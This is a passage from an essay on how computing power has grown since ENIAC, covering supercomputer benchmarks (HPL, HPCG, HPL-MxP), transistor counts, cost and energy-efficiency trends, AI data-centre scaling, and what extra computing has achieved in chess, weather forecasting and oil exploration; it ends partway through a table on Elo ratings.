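If only CPU cores counted, LineShine would have nearly thirteen times as many as El Capitan. If every arithmetic unit in a GPU counted, as in most GPU advertising, El Capitan would have about 658 million cores and LineShine would be far behind. Counting each GPU compute unit as a core, as the ranking does, falls between these two methods. A compute unit is more like a CPU core than an arithmetic unit is, because it fetches its own instructions, but it depends on a CPU to start its programs.

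Dividing HPL speed by the number of cores gives 159 gigaflop/s for both LineShine and El Capitan. The match is partly a coincidence, because El Capitan has a higher peak per core (249 gigaflop/s against 198) but achieves a smaller share of it. El Capitan's figure is also an average over very unequal cores, since its CPU cores supply only one or two percent of the machine's peak.

Core counts are no better for comparing machines of different ages. Sunway TaihuLight, the last Chinese machine to lead the list before LineShine, has 10,649,600 cores, almost as many as El Capitan, but reaches only 93 petaflop/s on HPL, about a twentieth of El Capitan's speed. TaihuLight has no GPUs either, so the difference doesn't come only from how cores are counted. LineShine has 29 percent more cores than TaihuLight and is 24 times as fast, mainly because each of its cores can do about sixteen times as many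 operations per cycle.

### Transistors in a whole machine

AMD gives the MI300A 146 billion transistors, including its caches but not the memory chips in the same package. El Capitan's processors therefore have

45,000 × 146 billion = 6.57 × 10^15 transistors,

or about 6.6 quadrillion. That is more than 350 billion switches for each of ENIAC's tubes, before memory.

Each MI300A has 128 gigabytes of memory, which its CPU cores and GPU share. At one transistor per bit, that memory has 1.02 or 1.10 trillion transistors, depending on the definition of a gigabyte. Across 45,000 chips, it adds 46 to 49 quadrillion transistors, for a total of 53 to 56 quadrillion. Memory makes up about 88 percent of the total. The estimate excludes the network chips, the flash storage and the control circuits inside the memory chips.

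John Gustafson, whose reply to Amdahl appeared in 1988, later made a similar estimate for TaihuLight. He put the processing part at about 400 trillion transistors and the memory at about 12 quadrillion, or 97 percent of the total. TaihuLight has 40,960 processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each. At one transistor per bit, that makes 10.5 quadrillion transistors using decimal gigabytes or 11.3 quadrillion using binary ones, slightly less than Gustafson's figure.

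Memory accounts for a smaller share of the transistors in El Capitan than in TaihuLight, because El Capitan has about 16 times as many transistors in its processors but only about four times as many in its memory. Its HPL speed is 19 times as high, so for these two machines the number of processor transistors is a fairly good guide to speed, unlike the number of cores.

The ranking's entry for LineShine does not include a transistor count for the LX2, and estimates based on the number of cores vary widely. By Gustafson's figures, TaihuLight has about 38 million processor transistors per core. At that rate, LineShine's processors would have about 0.5 quadrillion transistors. AMD's Venice has nearly 800 million per core, which would give LineShine's processors 11 quadrillion. The lower estimate is surely too low, because an LX2 core does much more arithmetic than a TaihuLight core.

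LineShine's memory is easier to estimate, because its HPL run sets a minimum. Meuer and colleagues list the problem as 37,647,359 equations with as many unknowns. The program normally keeps every coefficient in memory as a 64-bit number, and 37,647,359² coefficients of 8 bytes each take up 11.3 petabytes, or about 250 gigabytes per processor. At one transistor per bit, that is 91 quadrillion transistors. Including the processors, LineShine would have between 91 and 102 quadrillion, or more if the problem did not fill its memory. The uncertainty about the LX2 therefore has a fairly small effect on the total.

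### How Linpack works

In an HPL problem, every unknown appears in every equation. The computer first subtracts a multiple of one equation from each of the others to remove one unknown from them. It repeats this with the remaining equations until the last equation has only one unknown. It then solves that equation and works backwards to find the other unknowns.

When m equations remain, removing an unknown changes about m² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up 2m² for every m from 1 to N gives approximately

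(2/3) × N³ operations.

For LineShine, N is 37,647,359, so the run required about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which take 4.5 hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. El Capitan solved a smaller problem of 24,768,000 equations in about an hour and a half. That problem's coefficients filled 4.9 petabytes, roughly 85 percent of El Capitan's memory.

As in matrix multiplication, larger problems reuse their data more, and LineShine did about 25 million operations for every coefficient. A processor can do a lot of arithmetic on one small block of the table before loading another, which is why LineShine could reach 80 percent of its peak.

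The other four machines reached between 51 and 82 percent of their peaks. El Capitan's theoretical peak is higher than LineShine's, at 2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74, but El Capitan achieved only 64 percent of it.

Programs other than Linpack can use the whole of such a machine. 翁 reports that LineShine has run 22 applications at the scale of ten million cores.

### Why HPCG scores are so much lower

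HPCG, the test limited mainly by data movement, also solves a system of equations, but its equations represent a three-dimensional grid, like those used to simulate heat or air flow. Each point's equation involves only that point and its 26 nearest neighbours, so it has at most 27 coefficients, however large the grid.

The program starts with a guess and improves it over many rounds. In the main step of each round, it multiplies every coefficient by the current value of an unknown and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per coefficient. The table is far too large for the caches, so the chip must reread it from memory each round.

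A coefficient takes up 8 bytes, and recording which unknown it belongs to usually takes another 4. Two operations therefore need about 12 bytes, or 6 bytes per operation. The memory of an MI300A can deliver at most 5.3 trillion bytes a second, so

5.3 trillion / 6 = 0.88 teraflop/s

is roughly the most that one chip can do on this step, against a peak of 62.7. For all of El Capitan, the limit would be about 40 petaflop/s. Its actual score is 17.4. The calculation ignores other data that the program must read and the exchange of values between chips that hold adjoining parts of the grid. Each round also needs sums over the entire machine, and no chip can continue until they are ready.

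| Machine | Cores | HPL speed in petaflop/s | HPCG speed in petaflop/s | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 13,789,440 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0 percent |
| El Capitan | 11,340,000 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0 percent |
| Frontier | 9,066,176 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0 percent |
| Aurora | 9,264,128 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6 percent |
| Fugaku | 7,630,848 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6 percent |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 10,649,600 | 93 | 0.48 | 0.5 percent |
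| Earth Simulator | 43,776 | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 percent |

JUPITER Booster had no HPCG result in June. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, has a fifth of LineShine's speed on HPL but nearly three quarters of its speed on HPCG, because its processors have very fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed. The current Earth Simulator, also in Japan, has even faster memory relative to its arithmetic speed. It has less than 0.5 percent as many cores as TaihuLight but is about 55 percent faster on HPCG.

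A machine with fast memory but modest arithmetic speed may not qualify for the main ranking, the TOP500. Some entries on the HPCG list are missing from the TOP500 because their HPL scores were too low (HPCG, 2025).

### Why AI speeds look higher

A third test, HPL-MxP, allows lower precision. The computer first solves the same type of problem as HPL using shorter numbers, which quickly gives an approximate answer. It then uses 64-bit numbers to calculate how far that answer is from satisfying the equations, solves for a correction, and repeats these steps until the answer is accurate. The approximate solution takes about (2/3)N³ operations, but each correction takes only a few times N², so the corrections add little computation.

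El Capitan leads this test with 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its ordinary HPL score. Aurora reaches 11.6 exaflop/s and Frontier 11.4. LineShine comes fourth with 7.92, only 3.6 times its HPL score. TOP500 attributes this smaller gain to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision hardware. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought that LineShine's first place on HPL might be better evidence of China's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI.

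Chips gain a lot from short numbers because multiplying two numbers of n binary digits takes about n² one-bit products, as in long multiplication on paper. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, with the remaining bits for its sign and exponent, so multiplying two of them takes about 2,800 one-bit products. The most common 16-bit format has 11 significant digits and needs 121. Some AI chips now use 4-bit numbers, which have two significant digits and need four. The circuits for adding and for moving data don't shrink as much, so the whole chip gains less than these ratios suggest.

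Nvidia advertises 50 petaflop/s for one Rubin processor, which is a theoretical peak for 4-bit numbers. LineShine's HPL score was measured on one long calculation, whose answer has to be accurate to nearly the full precision of 64-bit numbers. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, although the peaks of 44 Rubins add up to LineShine's score and a single cabinet holds 72. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. AI chips extend its range by giving small groups of numbers a common scale factor, and neural networks can often tolerate the low precision.

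Newer AI chips can be slower on HPL. Eagle, a Microsoft machine in seventh place, has 2,073,600 cores, which corresponds to 14,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs and their CPUs. It reaches 561.2 petaflop/s on HPL, or 39 teraflop/s per GPU. The core count of CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, corresponds to 4,088 of the newer B200 GPUs. It reaches 135.4 petaflop/s on HPL, or 33 teraflop/s per GPU, 15 percent less than Eagle. A B200 has 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, but Nvidia used the additional transistors mostly for low-precision arithmetic. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and CHIE-4 is 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, the largest gain on the HPL-MxP list.

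### Machines outside the ranking

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The fastest newcomer was South Korea's HANGANG, in twelfth place with 342.6 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4 percent more than in June, and HANGANG accounts for about two fifths of the increase. The five exascale machines supply 38 percent of the total.

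Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this slow turnover to AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware. According to 翁, the organisers of the ranking also see growth moving to what they call AI factories.

Most of these data centres do not appear on the list. Entry is voluntary, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes the list as the 500 machines that "happened to submit" HPL results. The owner of an AI data centre has little reason to submit one. The run is short, about half an hour on Eagle, but engineers first have to tune the program for the machine. A score in 64-bit arithmetic is also of little use to customers who want to train neural networks, and a company may prefer not to reveal how much hardware it has.

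China's most capable machines are also missing, in their case because Beijing stopped submitting them in 2023 as relations with the United States worsened, according to TechSpot (2026). China had 18 systems on the November list and the United States had 163, but those numbers are a poor measure of each country's computing power.

Eagle's speed per GPU gives a rough estimate of how AI data centres compare with the ranked machines. In 2024 the American company xAI said that its Colossus data centre in Memphis had 100,000 H100s, about seven times as many as Eagle. At Eagle's rate, they would reach 3.9 exaflop/s on HPL, well above LineShine's speed two years later. Colossus's actual speed would depend on how well its network kept so many GPUs supplied with data.

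Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the world's installed AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. 翁, who relays the estimate, gives no date for it. It may already be too low, because the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

At Eagle's rate, 15 million H100s would reach 585 exaflop/s on HPL, 30 times as much as the whole TOP500. The real hardware would score far less, because H100 equivalents measure low-precision speed. By that measure one B200 counts as more than two H100s, although it is slower on HPL. Google's AI chips, TPUs, have no circuits for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

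Comparing transistor counts avoids the problem of precision, but the comparison is still rough. Fifteen million H100s would have 1.2 × 10^18 transistors, not counting memory, or about 180 times as many as El Capitan's processors. B200s with the same total 16-bit speed would have slightly more.

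## How fast computing grew over eighty years

Dividing LineShine's speed by ENIAC's gives the growth over one lifetime, but ENIAC had more than one speed. It did 5,000 additions a second but only about 385 multiplications. Linpack pairs each multiplication with a subtraction, so the closest match is one multiplication followed by one addition. ENIAC needed 2.8 milliseconds for the pair, which makes 714 operations a second. LineShine does 2.198 × 10^18, or 3.1 × 10^15 times as many. Over eighty years, the doubling time is

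T = 80 × ln 2 / ln(3.1 × 10^15) = 80 × 0.693 / 35.67 = 1.55 years.

The doubling time is 1.53 years if we count only ENIAC's multiplications and 1.64 years if we count only its additions. A year and a half is a fair summary either way, though it slightly understates the growth because ENIAC's numbers had ten digits and LineShine's have about sixteen.

The number of switches grew more slowly. ENIAC had 17,468 tubes, and El Capitan's processors have 6.57 quadrillion transistors, a count that is better known than LineShine's. That is 38.5 doublings, or one every 2.1 years. ENIAC's tubes also served as its memory, so it may be fairer to count the transistors in El Capitan's memory chips too, which shortens the doubling time to 1.9 years.

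Speed has grown more than the number of switches, mostly because clock rates have risen. LineShine's clock runs at 1.55 gigahertz, 15,500 times ENIAC's 100,000 pulses a second, which is a gain of 13.9 doublings. Adding the 38.5 doublings in switches gives 52.4, close to the 51.4 doublings in speed. By this rough account, which combines figures from two modern machines, a transistor today does no more arithmetic per clock step than one of ENIAC's tubes did.

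### From hand calculation to the personal computer

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. This range can show when growth was fast or slow and how it compares with progress before ENIAC, which a calculation from two machines cannot. The paper's unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80.

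For a long time, calculating aids helped only modestly. In 1909 Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, reported that a clerk with a machine needed one and a half minutes for a column of figures that took nine minutes by hand. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, the year ENIAC was unveiled, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion added fifty numbers in 75 seconds on average, against 120 for the calculator. Ordinary abacus users were much slower, and the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10 percent above hand calculation.

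Before the Second World War, the best machines were between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person. Progress then sped up sharply. Nordhaus's statistical test dates the change to 1944, although the data are too imprecise to reliably distinguish that year from the years around it.

The paper's abstract puts the total improvement since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times. The figures differ slightly in its summary table, which covers 1850 to 2006 and shows that speed rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion, computing per inflation-adjusted dollar by 7.1 trillion, and computing per hour's wages by 73 trillion. The range is wide mainly because it covers these three different measures. The last two differ by a factor of ten because an hour's wages bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

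To find the cost of a computation, Nordhaus assumed that a machine works 2,000 hours a year and that interest and depreciation each cost 10 percent of its price annually. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus running costs. Ten percent depreciation looks low for machines that newer models overtook so quickly, but even if the true hourly cost were three times as high, the improvement would still be in the trillions.

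The table shows how fast the inflation-adjusted cost fell in each period. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, for which the halving time is 0.693 divided by the rate. A rate of 69.3 percent means the cost halves every year.

| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost, percent a year | Halving time in years | Times cheaper after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 | 91 |
| 1955 to 1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 70 |
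| 1965 to 1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 1975 to 1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 | 1,700 |
| 1995 to 2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 | 440 |

Before 1945, the estimated fall was 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rapid fall began while computers still used vacuum tubes, about two decades before Moore's 1965 forecast.

Nordhaus could not explain the period of slow growth in the 1970s. A change in the mix of computers in his sample may have contributed. The median machine of the 1980s had half as much memory as that of the 1970s, probably because small, cheap personal computers had entered the sample alongside mainframes. This change affects the speed figures more than the cost figures, but it makes both harder to interpret as a record of technical progress.

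Official US statistics show a much slower fall in price. The government's index for computers and related equipment fell by 18.7 percent a year between 1969 and 2004, compared with about 51 percent for Nordhaus's cost of computing. This is partly because a computer's price covers more than computing. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. Disks, ports, software and the case did not become cheaper nearly as fast.

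Nordhaus estimates that American workers had about a thousandth of a unit of computing power per hour worked in 1900, about one unit by mid-century and 10^12 units by 2005. He warns against reading this as an equal gain in welfare. As computing became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable calculations. Computers, software and office equipment also made up only 0.1 percent of the capital stock in 1945, so even very fast progress in them did little for the economy as a whole. Their share had risen to 2.3 percent by 2000.

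### What linking different tests can distort

No single test can cover this whole period, because an adding machine cannot run a modern program and addition speed alone is a poor measure of a modern computer. Nordhaus used addition times for the early devices, then formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and other properties, and finally SPEC, a set of real programs that includes data compression, chess and weather-related modelling. He converted results from each test to the next using machines measured on both.

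One of the formulas, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows how much the definition matters. It sets computing power equal to

(6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8).

The denominator is the average time for an operation, with seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator measures how much information each operation handles, so it increases with larger memory and longer numbers.

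Nordhaus used this formula to check whether the links had introduced a drift. A 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. By the formula, it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series. The difference of about 15 percent is small for a series that spans so many orders of magnitude.

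But the check covers only arithmetic, and much of the 470 billion does not come from speed. A person's average time in the formula is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or 16.1 seconds. The Dell's is 0.35 billionths of a second, so it is 46 billion times as fast. The remaining factor of ten comes from the credit for memory and word length. Another equally reasonable definition could therefore change Nordhaus's headline figures tenfold.

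Modern tests also give different growth rates. On the same thirty personal computers, performance per dollar rose at a logarithmic rate of 38 percent a year on one set of office programs and 24 percent on another. From 1992 to 2002, a test for personal computers showed growth of 52 percent a year, while Nordhaus's series showed 62 percent. Over ten years, 52 percent yields about a 180-fold improvement and 62 percent about a 490-fold one. None of the tests weights its programs by their economic importance, so there is no good way to choose between them.

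Nordhaus thinks the bias, if any, makes the long-run fall in cost look too small. A test includes only programs that the computers of its time can run. The 2000 version of SPEC includes a simulation of the forces between quarks, which nobody would have put in a test in 1966. Early machines would look even worse on today's tasks than they do in the series. This argument is convincing about the direction of the bias but includes no estimate of its size. Nordhaus also considers all the data from before 1945 subject to large errors, and published estimates for some machines differ by a factor of three.

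### The falling cost of computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton extended this work to 2022 with the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of SPEC, which they linked in a similar way. A Cisco server, for example, scored 83 on one 2006 test and 9.86 on its 2017 successor. Dividing every 2017 score by 9.86 and multiplying by 83 puts both tests on the same scale. They then matched the scores to chip prices from retail and enthusiast websites and adjusted the prices for inflation.

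SPEC tests arithmetic on whole numbers and on numbers with a fractional part. For each, it measures how fast a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. The paper describes its rates of decline as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so a rate of 30 means a halving every year. The table gives them as halving times.

| What the test measures | Halving time of cost, 2000 to 2005, in years | 2005 to 2015 | 2015 to 2022 |
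|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Whole numbers, one task | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Fractional numbers, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Fractional numbers, one task | 1.9 | 3.6 | cost rose |
| Average of the four rates | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| GPUs, from 2006 | – | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Cost fell more slowly in each period than in the one before. The average halving time of 21 years for the last period exaggerates the slowdown, however, because it includes a test in which the cost of a single task with fractional numbers rose by about 15 percent a year. Without that test, the average is about 8 years. The rise may reflect demand from AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic as well as slower technical progress.

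The dates are also less certain than they look. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years in which the rate could change, so their method could not have detected a break in 2011 or 2013. Their working paper places the main slowdown after 2015, while *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), the journal version, dates it from 2010. SPEC results come mostly from high-end servers, so phones and home computers may have progressed differently.

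GPUs make the recent record look better. Their cost per operation at 32-bit precision kept falling by 17 percent a year after 2015. Combining GPU and CPU costs requires knowing how much computing people do on each, and no such data exist, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 1 percent of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10 percent a year, they did about 5 percent by 2022, and the combined cost fell by 4 percent a year after 2015. If their share grew by 30 percent a year, it reached about half, and the combined cost fell by 17 percent a year. When Coyle and Hampton instead based the weights on the mix of processors in the TOP500, the combined cost fell by 13 percent a year.

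The assumptions about GPUs matter less over the whole period. In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, Hampton (2023) estimates that computing was about 100 times cheaper in 2022 than in 2000 under the low assumption and nearly 300 times cheaper under the high one. Most of the fall in price happened before 2015.

Many organisations now rent computing over the internet instead of buying machines. Coyle and Hampton tracked the price of renting two common types of Amazon server in Britain and found that, adjusted for hardware performance, it fell to less than a tenth of its level a decade earlier. The steepest fall came around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, so the decline reflects competition as well as better chips.

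### Operations per unit of energy

Electricity use is a useful second measure of progress because kilowatt-hours need no adjustment for inflation. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) combined measurements of computers' power at full load with data on their speed. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) called this trend "Koomey's law". Most of the speed data came from Nordhaus, so the result does not independently confirm his speed figures.

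Efficiency improved quickly even before chips existed. It doubled every 1.35 years between ENIAC and the last tube computers in the sample, which date from 1958. Smaller tubes and lower currents made machines faster and saved power. The switch to transistors brought an even faster gain, and around 1960 the most efficient computers on sale were about a hundred times as efficient as the least efficient. Progress then slowed until chips arrived.

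Between 1975 and 2009, the speed of personal computers doubled every 1.50 years and their energy efficiency every 1.52 years, so a typical machine's power draw at full load hardly changed. Their total electricity use depended mainly on how many people bought them. The number in use rose from 2.1 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008, doubling about every three years.

The efficiency trend had slowed before Koomey and colleagues published it. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for the period after 2000, from work with Sam Naffziger of AMD. A later article in Electronic Design gives about 2.6 years. Computers become about 100 times as efficient in a decade if efficiency doubles every year and a half, but only 16 times as efficient if it doubles every two and a half years. The long-term average hid the slowdown because it included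 more than fifty years of faster growth.

These figures describe computers running at peak performance, which most seldom do. A laptop may run at its peak only 1 or 2 percent of the time, so its idle power matters more for battery life. Electronic Design reports that the efficiency of AMD's notebook chips in typical use doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Engineers achieved this largely by switching off idle parts of the chip. The gains from doing so shrink as idle power approaches zero.

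Supercomputers run near their peak. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the maximum energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The data cover 9,682 machines from thirty TOP500 lists (University of Granada, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*). Performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so the machines drew more and more power.

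ENIAC used 150 kilowatts for 714 operations a second, or 210 joules per operation. LineShine uses 19 trillionths of a joule per operation, so it is about 1.1 × 10^13 times as efficient. That is 43.3 doublings, or one every 1.85 years. Koomey's two rates, a doubling every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years after that, give nearly the same total of 54/1.6 + 26/2.6, or 43.8 doublings.

LineShine also draws 281 times as much power as ENIAC, which accounts for the other 8.1 of the 51.4 doublings in speed. Better hardware therefore accounts for about five sixths of the doublings. A machine with LineShine's efficiency would reach 7.8 petaflop/s on ENIAC's 150 kilowatts.

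### The TOP500 record since 1993

The TOP500 has used the same test since its first list, so its record needs no links between tests. The fastest machine in June 1993 reached 59.7 gigaflop/s. LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s, 33 years later, is 36.8 million times as much. The doubling time is

T = 33 × 0.693 / ln(36,800,000) = 22.87 / 17.42 = 1.31 years.

Breaking the period up gives a very different impression. The figures for 1993 and 2006 are those that Nordhaus took from the list.

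| List | Fastest machine | HPL speed | Doubling time since the previous row, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | – |
| November 2006 | Blue Gene/L | 280.6 teraflop/s | 1.1 |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93 petaflop/s | 1.1 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 exaflop/s | 1.7 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 4.0 |

Frontier was the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass one exaflop/s. In the four years after that, the top speed only doubled, whereas at the pace of 1993 to 2016 it would have risen more than tenfold. No faster machine had appeared by the November 2026 list, so the doubling time since Frontier is closer to 4.4 years.

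The top of the list is a poor guide to growth over short periods, because a single government project can change it. Growth at lower ranks is smoother, and it slowed earlier. According to eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*, the speed of the 500th machine grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008, doubling every 1.1 years, and by 55 percent a year after that, doubling every 1.6 years.

The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 309 petaflop/s in November 2014 to 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, doubling every 2.0 years on average. Even this total grows unevenly. It rose by 25 percent in the six months to June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and LineShine alone supplied well over half of the increase. It rose by only 4 percent in the next six months.

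Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's organisers, said in 2024 that growth had been slowing since 2017 and that nobody should expect a ten-exaflop/s machine by 2030 (HPCwire, *ISC 2024 Takeaways*, 2024). Going from LineShine's speed to ten exaflop/s takes 2.2 doublings. That would happen in 2029 at the average pace from 1993 to 2026, but not until 2035 at the pace since 2022.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

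AI computers have grown much faster than the machines in the TOP500 ranking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI systems from 2019 to early 2025. The theoretical 16-bit speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Pilz and colleagues put growth for the TOP500's fastest machine at 1.45-fold a year. That figure seems too low, since the 1993 and 2026 leaders imply 1.70-fold even with the recent slow years included.

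Much of this growth came from spending. The number of chips in a leading system rose 1.6-fold a year, and the speed of each chip also rose 1.6-fold. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation, so the speed that a dollar bought rose by only

2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32 times a year,

a doubling every two and a half years. Measured in doublings, about 70 percent of the growth in speed came from larger budgets. Power use doubled every year, while efficiency improved only 1.34-fold. For ENIAC and LineShine the proportions were the other way round, with most of the growth coming from efficiency.

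These estimates come from data covering only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues expect most of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Such errors affect the trend less than the figures for any single machine, provided they do not change systematically over time.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines GPU models from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16-bit precision and every 1.67 years at 32-bit, while price doubled every 5.03 years and power consumption every 15. Subtracting price doublings per year from speed doublings per year gives the growth in speed per dollar. For 16-bit arithmetic, this is 1/1.43 − 1/5.03, or 0.50 doublings a year, so speed per dollar doubled every two years.

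| Quantity | Doubling time in years | Doubling time per dollar, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 | 3.5 to 15 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 9.5 to 10.6 |

The slow growth in 64-bit speed helps explain the TOP500's recent trend, because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic. It also shows why chips have no single rate of progress. Nvidia's supporters often cite "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, which says that GPU performance doubles in little more than a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this rate comes from comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which nearly doubles it. At four bits, designers have little room left to shorten the numbers further.

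Their 32-bit result is more favourable than Coyle and Hampton's halving time of 3.7 years after 2015, partly because the periods and the choice of chips differ. Coyle and Hampton used a broad sample of GPUs, while Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such samples give too much weight to models that few people use. A narrow sample of data-centre chips better reflects what AI companies can buy, but a broad sample is a better guide for everyone else.

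Individual machines have become far more expensive. ENIAC's contract was for $486,804, roughly $8 million in today's money. The US government's Summit, the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had grown to 200,000 AI chips. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts, seven times as much as LineShine.

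Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit at 16-bit arithmetic, but it cost 35 times as much and used 23 times the power. A dollar therefore bought less than twice as much speed as it had six years earlier, compared with about five times as much on the trend for leading systems. The comparison is unusually unfavorable to Colossus because Summit was far above the trend for its time and governments often get large discounts on hardware.

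## What more computing has achieved in practice

Nordhaus warned against treating a trillionfold gain in computing as an equal gain in welfare. For example, the computing power that the US weather agency NOAA used for its forecasts grew roughly a hundred-million-fold between 1972 and 2017, while the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit to 3.0 (3.2 degrees Celsius to 1.7).

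These figures come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares computing power with results in five fields. For each field, the paper fits a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power, and R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

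| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the computing | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88 percent |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49 percent |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94 percent |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87 percent |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85 percent |

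Searching ahead in chess shows why equal steps forward can take ever larger amounts of computing. If a program considers 10 moves at every turn, it has to examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million, or 100 times as many, to look six turns ahead.

Weather models also need much more computing for each gain in detail, because a finer grid has many more points and requires shorter time steps. The European forecasting centre reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results spread, which can multiply the work by 50 to 100.

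Predicting the weather further ahead with the same accuracy takes much more computing. The fitted line for errors in five-day forecasts has the same slope as the line for three-day forecasts but lies 0.94 degrees higher. Error falls by 0.33 degrees with each tenfold increase in computing, so closing that gap takes 2.85 tenfold increases, or about 700 times the computing. NOAA's computing power grew by about 50 percent a year, so five-day forecasts became as good as three-day forecasts had been about sixteen years earlier.

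The oil result is the weakest of the five. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but were left with only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's success rates jumped implausibly between 0 and 100 percent. They estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, while the depletion of easy sites lowered it by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so these estimates imply a gain of 228 points from computing and a loss of 294 from depletion, though the rate itself can only range from 0 to 100 percent. Computing power and depletion both grew steadily, so their effects are very hard to separate in the data.

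### Elo ratings and the choice of scale

Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential increases in computing produce only linear improvements in results. Economists more often assume a power law, in which each doubling of an input multiplies the output by the same factor, which is less than two. Which description fits the chess data depends on how one measures skill.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

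1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The odds, meaning the points the player scores for each point the opponent scores, are then 10^(d/400). For d = 242, the odds are 10^0.605, or about 4. The table starts from two equal players and changes the computing power of one, assuming the fitted slope holds throughout.

| Computing power compared with the opponent's | Rating difference | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
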